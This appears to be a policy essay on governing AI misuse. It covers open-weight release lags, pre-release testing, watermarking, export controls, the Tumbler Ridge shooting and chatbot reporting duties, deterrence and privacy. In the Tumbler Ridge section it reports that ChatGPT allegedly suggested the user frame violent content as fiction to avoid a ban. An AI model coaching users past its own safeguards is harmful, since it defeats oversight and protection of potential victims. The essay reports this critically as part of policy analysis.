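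### How much time the restriction of Mythos 5 bought

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. If Moonshot kept to its promised date of 4 November, anyone could download an open-weight model of similar hacking ability just under five months later.

The earlier Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, is arguably a better starting point, because Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 only modestly better on cyber tests. Counting from April to November gives a head start of about seven months. It was shorter for some kinds of attack, because GLM-5.3 could already build complete attacks in August. But on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 only matched closed models from six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview came out.

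Anthropic gained the months before a competitor caught up by keeping Mythos's weights private. Users still couldn't have obtained a private copy if Anthropic had offered the model to the public as a hosted service, as it did with Fable. Limiting access to selected partners made misuse of Anthropic's own service less likely, and perhaps made distillation harder.

Other closed models reduced the advantage sooner. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview. But OpenAI could still monitor the use of GPT-5.5.

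The public also learned late that the head start had ended. AISI published its comparison about a month after the weights were due to be released, so attackers may have had the model for weeks before defenders knew how capable it was. AISI could have tested the model in late October, because Moonshot was already selling access to it then. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to catch up sometime in 2027 with the closed models of December 2026.

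### Testing a model before release

Developers can learn most about a model's dangers before publication, while they can still decide not to publish it. But testing only the finished model is not enough, because attackers can retrain it. Tse and colleagues recommend testing the most dangerous version others could make. Testers should try to remove the model's refusals and train it further on dangerous material, then measure what it can do.

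OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In one test of the practical know-how and troubleshooting that laboratory biology requires, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's best closed models. The top models in the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that OpenAI released gpt-oss despite concluding that doing so could add to biological risk. Other open-weight models scored about as well, so the additional danger was smaller than the score alone suggests.

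Zhang mainly complains that developers often don't say which attacker they have in mind. He wants them to specify six things before testing: the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and available time. Developers who assume a lone novice with a week and $500 may find no danger in a model that would greatly help five biologists with a year and a laboratory.

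A skilled team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result, which a novice can then download and misuse. Tests of the risk from small actors should therefore give inexperienced users a model that experts have modified. Testing only the changes a novice could make alone would underestimate the danger.

Developers can also keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing material, such as text about pathogens, from its training data. Restoring that knowledge through later training is much harder than removing a model's refusals. Tse and colleagues consider filtering the data this way one of the most durable defences available, with no measured loss on unrelated tasks. However, someone who has the missing material can give it to the model to read. The method also seems less promising for hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to repair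 software as to attack it.

Tse and colleagues would have developers sort models by danger and publish only the safest without conditions. Developers would release models of intermediate risk first to selected testers or approved users, and withhold the most dangerous. They would also restrict open-weight models at a lower level of danger than hosted ones, because they cannot add safeguards to open-weight models after release. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then through its API, and finally as a download. This gave defenders some time with the model, but it did not stop GLM-5.3 from becoming a capable attack tool available to anyone.

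Tests before release miss risks that the testers don't think of, such as software written a year later that makes the model more capable. They can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. They also don't cover models whose developers choose not to test. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

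### Watching the sites that distribute models and the companies that run them

After a model's weights are published, most people still get the model through a company other than its developer. Download sites such as Hugging Face and the Chinese site ModelScope can remove versions advertised as lacking safeguards, or ask people to identify themselves before downloading the most dangerous models. Tse and colleagues think these sites and the companies that deploy the models are the main remaining places for know-your-customer checks.

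Operators of download sites cannot see how people use a model after downloading it. They would also have many models to check, since Hugging Face held more than two million public models by 2025. People often upload altered versions without the original's conditions of use, and anyone with a copy can share it elsewhere. Checks at download sites would therefore catch careless users but miss anyone who gets the file from a friend, from another site, or before the checks begin.

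People can also ignore licence terms. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes. A lone attacker has even less reason than an army to respect a licence.

Companies that run open-weight models for customers are much better placed to monitor use, because they can read the requests. These companies matter most for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the file is 1.5 terabytes and would fill the memory of 19 H100 chips. Few individuals own that much hardware, so most small actors who want this model will have to use a hosting company or rent the chips.

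A hosting company may not block misuse. AISI used Kimi through Moonshot's own service, where the company could have blocked the requests, but no safeguard interfered. An attacker can also look for the least careful of the many companies that offer the same model, which is impossible with a closed model that only one provider runs. Rules for hosting companies would therefore have to cover most of them to be effective, and would still not reach people who use hosting companies abroad.

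This way of monitoring the best open-weight models is also temporary. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that continues, many people will be able to run a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro at home by late 2027, and no hosting company will see their requests.

### Tracing copies and what they write

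A developer can help investigators identify the model behind a scam website by adding a fingerprint before release, for example by training the model to answer a secret, meaningless question with a particular phrase. If the website's chatbot gives that phrase when asked the question, it is probably a copy of that model. Researchers who have the weights of two models can also compare them to work out whether one descends from the other.

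A watermark marks the text a model writes. In one common design, a secret rule divides the possible next words into two equal groups each time, and the model slightly favours one of them. A reader notices nothing, but someone who knows the rule can count. With no watermark, a passage of T words should contain about T/2 favoured words, and the count G differs from this by chance. The standard measure of how unusual the count is:

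z = (G - T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose 130 of 200 words come from the favoured group. Then z is about 4.2, a score that ordinary text reaches only about once in 90,000 passages. If the user rewrites half of the words, the count might fall to 115 and z to 2.1. About one ordinary passage in 60 scores that high, so an email company checking millions of messages would get far too many false alarms.

The provider of a hosted model can watermark text on its own servers by making the model favour a certain group of words. With an open-weight model, the user controls how the model chooses words and can switch the watermark off. Developers have tried to train the watermark into the weights instead, but further training can remove it. Watermarks are also poorly suited to computer code, because a program often works only if the model picks one particular word, which leaves few chances to favour the group.

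Even a perfect watermark identifies only the model, not the person who used it. If a phishing email came from a copy of GLM-5.3, the police would know only that the sender was one of perhaps millions of people with access to that model. A developer could give each approved user a slightly different copy, so that a leaked file could be traced to the person who leaked it, but this requires restricting who can download the model.

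Marks are more useful to a developer or regulator that wants to know how widely a model has spread and which altered versions are popular. They don't help detect anyone who makes the effort to remove them or who never puts the output where others can examine it.

### Learning from misuse elsewhere

Providers of hosted models can help detect misuse of open-weight models indirectly. If Anthropic sees romance scammers start using AI to write in their victims' dialect, other scammers are probably doing the same with open-weight models. Tse and colleagues recommend using such evidence, along with checks on publicly available altered models and a shared system for reporting incidents. Banks could then warn their customers about the new scam without knowing which model each scammer uses.

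This reveals methods rather than offenders, and it assumes that people behave similarly on both kinds of model, which may not be true of the most dangerous users. Someone who wants help with a pathogen and knows that hosted models block such requests may never try one, so the providers would have nothing to report. Investigators would have to find that person through other evidence, such as an order for DNA. For hacking, they can examine victims' computers or find servers that the attackers left exposed, as Fagerland did with the hackers who used Cairn.

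### Where export controls can still work

The export controls of June 2026 applied to hosted models, which Anthropic was able to switch off for everyone. Published weights are harder to control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Most of the possible controls apply before a model's weights are published. A government can limit a foreign developer's supply of advanced chips, its use of rented ones, or its access to American models that it might copy through distillation. It could also require an American developer to get a licence before sending unpublished weights abroad. Because these measures act on the companies that build models, they could delay the next version of Kimi but would not stop a small actor from using a version they have already downloaded.

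Smugglers also get around export controls on chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months (Gomes, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). Chinese developers have also produced strong models despite the controls, beginning with DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Stopping distillation may be more promising. If The Decoder's explanation of Kimi K3's poor results is right, blocking the answers competitors would most like to copy delayed at least one open-weight model's hacking abilities, though apparently by only a few months.

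### Whether developers should hold back dangerous models

Since every kind of monitoring after publication misses somebody, many people want developers to withhold dangerous models. Their main argument is that developers can publish a withheld model later but cannot undo a release that came too early.

A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that a model would cause a harm of size H, and s the chance that further testing would reveal the danger in time. Let q be the chance that somebody else publishes an equally dangerous model anyway, and D the cost of the delay to honest users. Waiting is worthwhile if:

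D < p × s × (1 - q) × H

Suppose publishing a model's weights carries a 2 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and testing first would reveal the danger half the time. If nobody else is about to publish a similar model, delaying release to test it is worth up to $100 million. A 90 percent chance that somebody else will publish one reduces that to $10 million.

Much of the disagreement is about q. Supporters of open models point out that banning one company's model achieves little when another offers a similar one. But if every developer reasons this way, each can use the others as an excuse. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in danger can add up to a large one. If each of ten releases makes attacks 5 percent more damaging than the last, the total increase is 63 percent, even though no single release looked reckless.

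In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, and their colleagues examine how a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI might come about. They look for mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to it, and finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Such predictions are useful because after a real attack, each side will be tempted to say that it was right all along. An attack using an altered open-weight model would support restricting release, while better monitoring would have been the more relevant remedy if the attacker had used a hosted model whose provider ignored the warning signs.

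No such attack has happened so far, but Özcan and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of safety while the models keep improving.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access can make misuse harder to detect. People who lose access to a useful model look for another, and may turn to smuggled chips, a foreign provider or a private copy that nobody monitors. He expects this mainly when governments restrict access without offering an alternative. If they also provided a monitored and subsidised service, more people would stay where somebody could detect misuse. He also thinks restriction would be unfair to poorer countries. A 2024 study he cites found that only 30 countries had public cloud centres with the chips used for AI, so for many others an open-weight model is the most realistic way to run their own AI.

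He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. That shows how readily people ignore a ban on something useful. But the survey was about public AI services, which are mostly hosted, so the providers could still see the requests that employees were hiding from their employers. The smuggled chips, similarly, are evidence about organisations that need a great deal of compute, not about a lone attacker.

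Gomes's argument works better against restrictions on hosted models than against restrictions on publishing weights. For example, the customers who lost access to Fable in June 2026 could switch to a private copy of GLM-5.2. Someone who runs open-weight models on a private computer is already unmonitored. If developers stopped publishing better models, that person could keep the old one, find a foreign one or move to a hosted service. Only moving to a hosted service would affect monitoring, and it would make misuse easier to detect.

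Withholding models also takes a useful tool away from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach involving OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who considers this claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face is a technology company with skilled engineers, so its success is weak evidence of what a hospital could do with the same model.

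### Developers that have stopped publishing their best models

Some developers have begun to withhold weights, though no law requires it. Meta and Alibaba became known for their open-weight Llama and Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, as available only through an API. The companies may have reasons other than safety, since a company can charge more for a model that nobody else can offer.

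If enough developers did the same, the lag would grow and q in the calculation above would fall, giving the remaining developers a stronger reason to hold back. But the lag depends on the best model anyone publishes, not on how many companies publish. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.6 Plus on its own servers in the spring, but Moonshot still offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a download in November.

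## What happens to a flagged user: reporting, deterrence and privacy

Flagging an account prevents harm only if somebody acts on the flag. Closing the account may be enough to stop a fraudster who depends on the model, but someone planning a shooting can go ahead without it. The provider then has to decide whether to tell the police, often knowing nothing about the person except what they typed.

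### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and then five children and an educator at the secondary school, before dying by suicide. The Government of British Columbia (2026) puts the number of wounded at 27. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence, but it had not told the police.

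Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer the case, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

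Mother Jones (2026), whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI staff debated whether to notify the police before company leaders decided against it. A lawsuit on behalf of a wounded girl claims that OpenAI's software had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If so, either the reviewers rejected the software's finding of planning, or the label was a broad category that also covers less serious conversations.

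The police had information that OpenAI presumably lacked. They had gone to the shooter's home in 2023 after the shooter started a fire there, and they had once confiscated guns from the house, which the household later got back. The shooter used other guns in the attack. The shooter also had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospital treatment. OpenAI knew about the conversations but the police did not, and someone who had seen all of this information would have had more reason to worry than either did.

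Much of what is publicly known about the conversations emerged after the attack, so it would be unfair to judge the June 2025 decision by it. The shooter had opened another ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. In September 2026, Mother Jones journalist Mark Follman described what he had seen of both accounts. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the shooter told ChatGPT about the ban, and that the chatbot suggested presenting violent content as fictional or hypothetical to avoid another one. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a further media report, from November, alleging that ChatGPT had given advice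 on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories.

OpenAI has not told Follman whether its systems ever flagged the second account. If they flagged it and nobody acted, the reviewers failed again. If they did not, the detector missed a user whom OpenAI had already banned for the same kind of conversation.

Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police would have had eight months to act on it, but they had already dealt with the shooter several times. The ban did not prevent the attack. One Canadian law-enforcement source told Mother Jones that OpenAI seemed to be limiting its own risk by letting the person go to another chatbot.

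OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, so reviewers can now refer a case even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a public letter in April (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

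### What providers may report and what they must report

OpenAI broke no law by staying silent, and it would have broken none in the United States either. Heather Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the US Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving the government the contents of customers' messages. A provider may disclose them if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay, but it is not required to.

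American law is stricter about child sexual abuse material. A provider that learns of such material on its service must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children's CyberTipline. The centre passes the reports to the police. A large provider that fails to report can be fined up to $850,000. The law does not require providers to search for the material.

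Van Dort proposes a similar duty for serious threats of violence. Providers would report them to a tipline, and a body of independent experts would decide which ones the police should see. She points to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which already requires online platforms to report content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety. That law mainly concerns services that store or publish users' posts, so it is less clear how far it covers private chatbot conversations.

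Canada considered a duty to report in 2021 but dropped the idea after strong opposition. After the shooting, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a clear legal threshold. He argued that it would also protect companies from privacy complaints, because they would be following the law, according to paNOW's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026).

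In June 2026, Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026). Under the bill, if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human being is available. The company must also tell a new regulator what criteria it uses, "if any", to decide when to notify the police, and how many times it has done so. The bill does not require chatbot companies to report threats, but later regulations could add other measures for such emergencies, which might include a duty to report.

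| Measure | What it says about a user who threatens violence | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | The provider may tell the authorities in an emergency | In force |
| Canadian privacy law | The provider may tell the authorities in an emergency | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms must report serious threats to life or safety | In force |
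| Canada's Bill C-34 | The chatbot must offer human help; the company must disclose its criteria for telling the police | In committee, with amendments due in the new year |
| Van Dort's tipline | The provider must report serious threats, and experts decide what the police see | A proposal, not a bill |

The bill could still change, but the committee had only one day of public testimony left in early December (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Even if the bill passes quickly, the law firm DLA Piper expects that some provisions may take years to come into force, because the government still has to write most of the detailed rules (*An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety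 bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

The proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents. But the examples PYMNTS gives involve dangerous behavior by models, such as trying to evade human oversight, rather than threats by users. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), so companies may eventually face different rules in different states.

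Courts may act before legislatures do. Victims' families have sued OpenAI in California, and in September British Columbia did the same, alleging that the company failed to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. If a court extended this duty to chatbot companies, they would have to report some threats even without a new law.

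### How many warnings the police can use

A lower threshold for reporting catches more attackers but also sends the police more harmless people. Let p be the chance that a flagged user will carry out an attack, e the chance that a referral would prevent it, and H the harm it would do. C is the cost of a referral, including police time and the distress of an innocent person who finds officers at the door. A referral is worthwhile if:

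p × e × H > C

Suppose an attack would kill eight people. At the value American regulators usually place on preventing a death, the harm, H, is roughly $100 million. If a referral costs $10,000 and has a 10 percent chance of preventing the attack, it is worthwhile whenever p, the probability that the user would attack, is above 0.1 percent. It can therefore make sense to refer nearly 1,000 people when only one of them would attack, even though the referral would probably fail to stop that person. A company that waits for "credible and imminent" planning is probably using a much higher threshold, so the calculation supports OpenAI's change.

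However, e depends on how many other referrals the police receive. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users when Mother Jones wrote about the case. If OpenAI referred one user in 100,000 each year, the police would receive 8,000 referrals worldwide, and experienced officers might be able to investigate each one. If it referred one in 1,000, the police would receive 800,000, and most would get only a few minutes' attention. If that reduced e from 10 percent to 0.5 percent, a referral would be worthwhile only if p was above 2 percent. A low threshold for referral can therefore protect people less than a higher one.

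Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks the police should hear about a real concern even when the threat is not imminent. But she told paNOW that the police lack the capacity to receive every suspicion, and that a law requiring this is "just not workable". She wants legislators to consider a narrowly drafted reporting duty.

The CyberTipline received more than 36 million reports in 2023, and researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police struggled to identify the ones that would lead to a child in danger. Reports of violent threats would be even harder to sort. An image of child abuse is illegal in itself, and software can often recognise it by checking it against a database of known images. But a violent story is usually legal, and whether it is a threat depends on what the writer intends.

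Penalties can make over-reporting worse. If a company pays a large fine for missing a threat and nothing for reporting an innocent person, it has an incentive to report doubtful cases too. American banks, which face such penalties, sent the government about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023. A law could reduce this incentive by protecting companies that follow a reasonable procedure, even if their decisions turn out to be wrong. The law also has to prevent under-reporting, because a company that must report only the threats it knows about can avoid the duty by looking for fewer.

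More referrals would help only if someone responds to them well. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that the police have often reacted badly to reports. A visit from armed officers can also frighten someone in a mental health crisis and lead to violence. Threat assessment teams, which bring together police and mental health specialists, can instead talk to the person's school or family and find out whether there is a danger. An expert tipline would be most useful if it could call on these teams as well as the police.

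Some warnings also come too late for a referral to prevent an attack. Two people died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Three minutes before the shooting began, the alleged gunman asked ChatGPT how to release a shotgun's safety catch, according to chat logs. In earlier conversations, he had expressed suicidal thoughts and asked what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union was busiest. Any one of these messages could have come from a harmless user, so a reviewer would have had to consider them together.

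Reviewers may also see very little of what people write at work. OpenAI has more than 9 million users on business plans, which largely prevent the company from seeing customers' conversations, although it reserves the right to check them for safety. An industry source told Mother Jones that companies often can't see violent ideas on these accounts at all. This gap may be serious, because most of the about half a dozen chatbot cases one threat assessment specialist had recently seen concerned violence in a workplace.

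### Whom the threat of punishment deters

Monitoring can also prevent misuse by making people afraid of getting caught. In the simplest economic model, an offender gives up if:

chance of being caught × penalty > expected gain

Suppose a hacker expects to make $50,000 from a break-in and considers a prison sentence as bad as losing $1 million. He gives up if he thinks he has more than a 5 percent chance of being caught. In this model, doubling the chance of being caught would have the same effect as doubling the penalty.

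Real offenders respond more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. Daniel Nagin, an American criminologist, found much better evidence for the first effect in his research review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Lengthening already long sentences deters few people, perhaps because offenders care less about their tenth year in prison than their first, and many do not know what the sentence is. This favours monitoring over harsher laws against AI misuse, provided that offenders know about the monitoring, since secret monitoring may catch people but cannot deter them.

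The finding also shows why closing an account is a weak deterrent. A scammer who loses a free account can open another in minutes, so even a high chance of a ban hardly matters. The provider can strengthen the deterrent by checking identities or reporting offenders to the police.

For several kinds of attacker, deterrence fails:

- **People who expect to die.** Prison means nothing to them. Suicidal feelings are a core factor in many mass shootings, and some shooters also want to become notorious, so they may even welcome attention.
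- **People beyond the reach of the law.** A hacker in a country that will not arrest or extradite him may face almost no chance of punishment. If he thinks the chance is 0.1 percent, the penalty would have to be equivalent to a loss of $50 million to deter the break-in above, which is more than most people could ever lose.
- **People running a model at home.** No provider sees their requests, so monitoring models does not increase their chance of being caught. The police can still find them through stolen money, their victims' computers or purchases of materials.

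Monitoring can still help with suicidal attackers if it leads somebody to intervene before the attack. Many reveal their plans in advance, which specialists call "leakage". On social media, friends or strangers may notice and tell someone. But normally only the company can see a chatbot conversation, so if the company doesn't act, probably nobody else will.

Deterrence and early warning can also work against each other. If people know that a provider reports threats, a careful attacker will avoid its service or disguise his questions, and the provider will lose a chance to notice him. Those who still talk openly will include many impulsive or distressed people, for whom talking to a counsellor may be better than a visit from the police.

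### What monitoring costs everyone else

To find a few offenders, providers have to process everyone's conversations, including very private ones. The harm this can do to users depends mainly on how long the provider keeps the conversations and who can obtain them.

Investigators can connect suspicious requests made weeks apart only if the provider has kept records of them. Anthropic requires users of Fable 5 to accept such retention. This is awkward for law firms and hospitals that have promised their clients confidentiality and would prefer immediate deletion. Stored conversations can also leak, and courts can demand them for reasons unrelated to misuse. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. OpenAI had to keep saving them until September.

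Identity checks create another set of sensitive records. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had attacked one of its contractors and may have obtained photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users. Many of these users had submitted the documents to prove their age.

Several governments want more checks of this kind to protect children. Bill C-34 would ban accounts for under-16s on some social media services, though not on chatbots. MediaPolicy.ca expects services to recognise most adults from their search and posting history, and to require photo identification or a face scan from anyone who seems close to 16. In the United States, the GUARD Act would require users of AI companions to prove their age with identity documents, biometric data or financial data, according to The Record. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April (Senator Hawley's office,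 *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). These rules would make it harder for anyone to use AI anonymously, but would not catch attackers.

People who feel watched may also stop asking legitimate questions. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell suddenly after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. Reading these articles was legal, and most of the people who stopped were probably students or curious readers. The effect could be stronger with chatbots, because users type their own thoughts. Someone with unwanted violent thoughts, a common symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder, might avoid asking for help if they believed the police would be told.

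Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, makes the civil-liberties case against Bill C-34 in an opinion article for the Epoch Times. He argues that a company has to monitor every conversation to interrupt those in which someone expresses a violent intention. Because the company faces unclear duties and fines of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, he says, it will report people unnecessarily to be safe. The police would then receive private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain.

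Neilson is right that a chatbot cannot interrupt a threat unless some system has read it. His point about excessive reporting is weaker, because the bill would not fine a company for failing to notify the police. The bill could still lead to some excessive reporting, since a company that has to show a regulator its criteria may not want to look careless. In its official review, the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government accepts that the bill affects important rights, including freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches. The bill also leaves dozens of key questions to later regulations, as Geist notes in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), so nobody can yet say how far the monitoring would go.

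### How to make monitoring less intrusive

Providers can learn a good deal about misuse without having employees read conversations. Anthropic's tool Clio works roughly like this:

1. A model summarises each conversation in a sentence or so, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software groups together conversations with similar summaries.
3. A model gives each group a title and a description, such as "writing messages that pretend to come from a bank".
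4. Clio removes groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a further automated check looks for descriptions that might still identify someone.
5. Staff see the remaining groups and how large they are.

Automated analysis that groups similar conversations works well for discovering a new type of scam that hundreds of people are trying. It is much less useful for finding a lone attacker, because it removes small groups to protect privacy and will probably remove his conversations too. The provider also has to examine individual accounts before it can ban or report anyone. Automated analysis can therefore reduce the number of conversations that people read, but it cannot replace human review entirely.

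A narrow trigger for reporting would also protect most users. Under Bill C-34, content might justify telling the police if it gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. A reporting duty limited to such content would exclude drug use, tax evasion and political opinions. Legislators could also forbid the police to use a referral to investigate minor offences mentioned in the same conversation. Otherwise, a system that people accepted because it might prevent a massacre could gradually be used to enforce every law. OpenAI's published policy in August 2025 already set one limit, which was not to refer users who threatened only to harm themselves.

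Independent review could control both the companies and the police. Bostrom suggested that several separate bodies should have to approve access under his far more intrusive surveillance scheme, and a milder safeguard could work here. In an emergency, a provider would send the conversation to the police immediately, and a judge or regulator would review the decision afterwards. In less urgent cases, experts would review the conversation before it was sent. The regulator could publish how many referrals each company made and how many led the police to a real danger. If a company made 10,000 referrals and only five were useful, its threshold for referral would probably be too low.

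Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* describes similar requests from a Canadian digital-rights group. The group wants the new regulator to be more independent and companies' safety plans to include protections for users' rights.

People who are wrongly flagged also need a way to appeal. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures to show a doctor. Google's software flagged the images as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, so he lost years of emails and photographs. An outside reviewer with the power to overrule Google could have examined the evidence and ordered the company to restore his access.

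### How these burdens compare with those of restriction

Restriction also burdens people who have done nothing wrong, but it does so in a different way.

| | Monitoring | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost? | Every user gives up some privacy, and a few innocent people face a ban or a police investigation | Everyone outside the approved group |
| What do innocent people lose? | Privacy, and occasionally an account or their reputation | The benefits of the model |
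| Do they know? | Often not, unless the provider or the police contact them | Usually, because the model refuses them or is unavailable |
| Can the mistake be corrected? | The provider can restore an account but cannot make others forget a private conversation | The government can restore access, but not the work people missed |

Restricting access also affects people whom nobody suspects of misuse. The export controls of June 2026 cut every Fable user off from the model for more than two weeks. Most users of a monitored service never notice the monitoring, which makes it easier to live with but also makes abuse of the monitoring harder to detect. Millions of people can complain the same day a government switches off a popular model, but if it quietly demands the conversations of a few journalists, they may never find out.

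Monitoring also places its heaviest burden on a small number of people. Suppose a service has 100 million users and wrongly reports 1,000 of them to the police each year. The average user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrongly reported that year, which may seem acceptable if it prevents a shooting. The risk is higher for crime novelists, researchers who study extremism and people with mental illnesses, because they are more likely to write about violence. Restricting the whole service would treat users more equally, but it would deprive all of them of something useful.

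Many forms of restriction also require monitoring. A virologist who wants access to a restricted model has to prove who she is, and the provider keeps watching her account in case somebody else uses it. She may lose more privacy than an ordinary user of a monitored model. A complete ban on selling or publishing a model avoids this because nobody has to hand over personal information, but then honest users can't use the model at all.

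Open-weight models currently let people avoid these intrusions. A doctor who doesn't want a company to store her patients' details can run a model on her own computer. If governments prevented developers from publishing capable models, she would have to accept a provider's monitoring or use a weaker model. But allowing publication also gives privacy to people who ask these models how to plan an attack.
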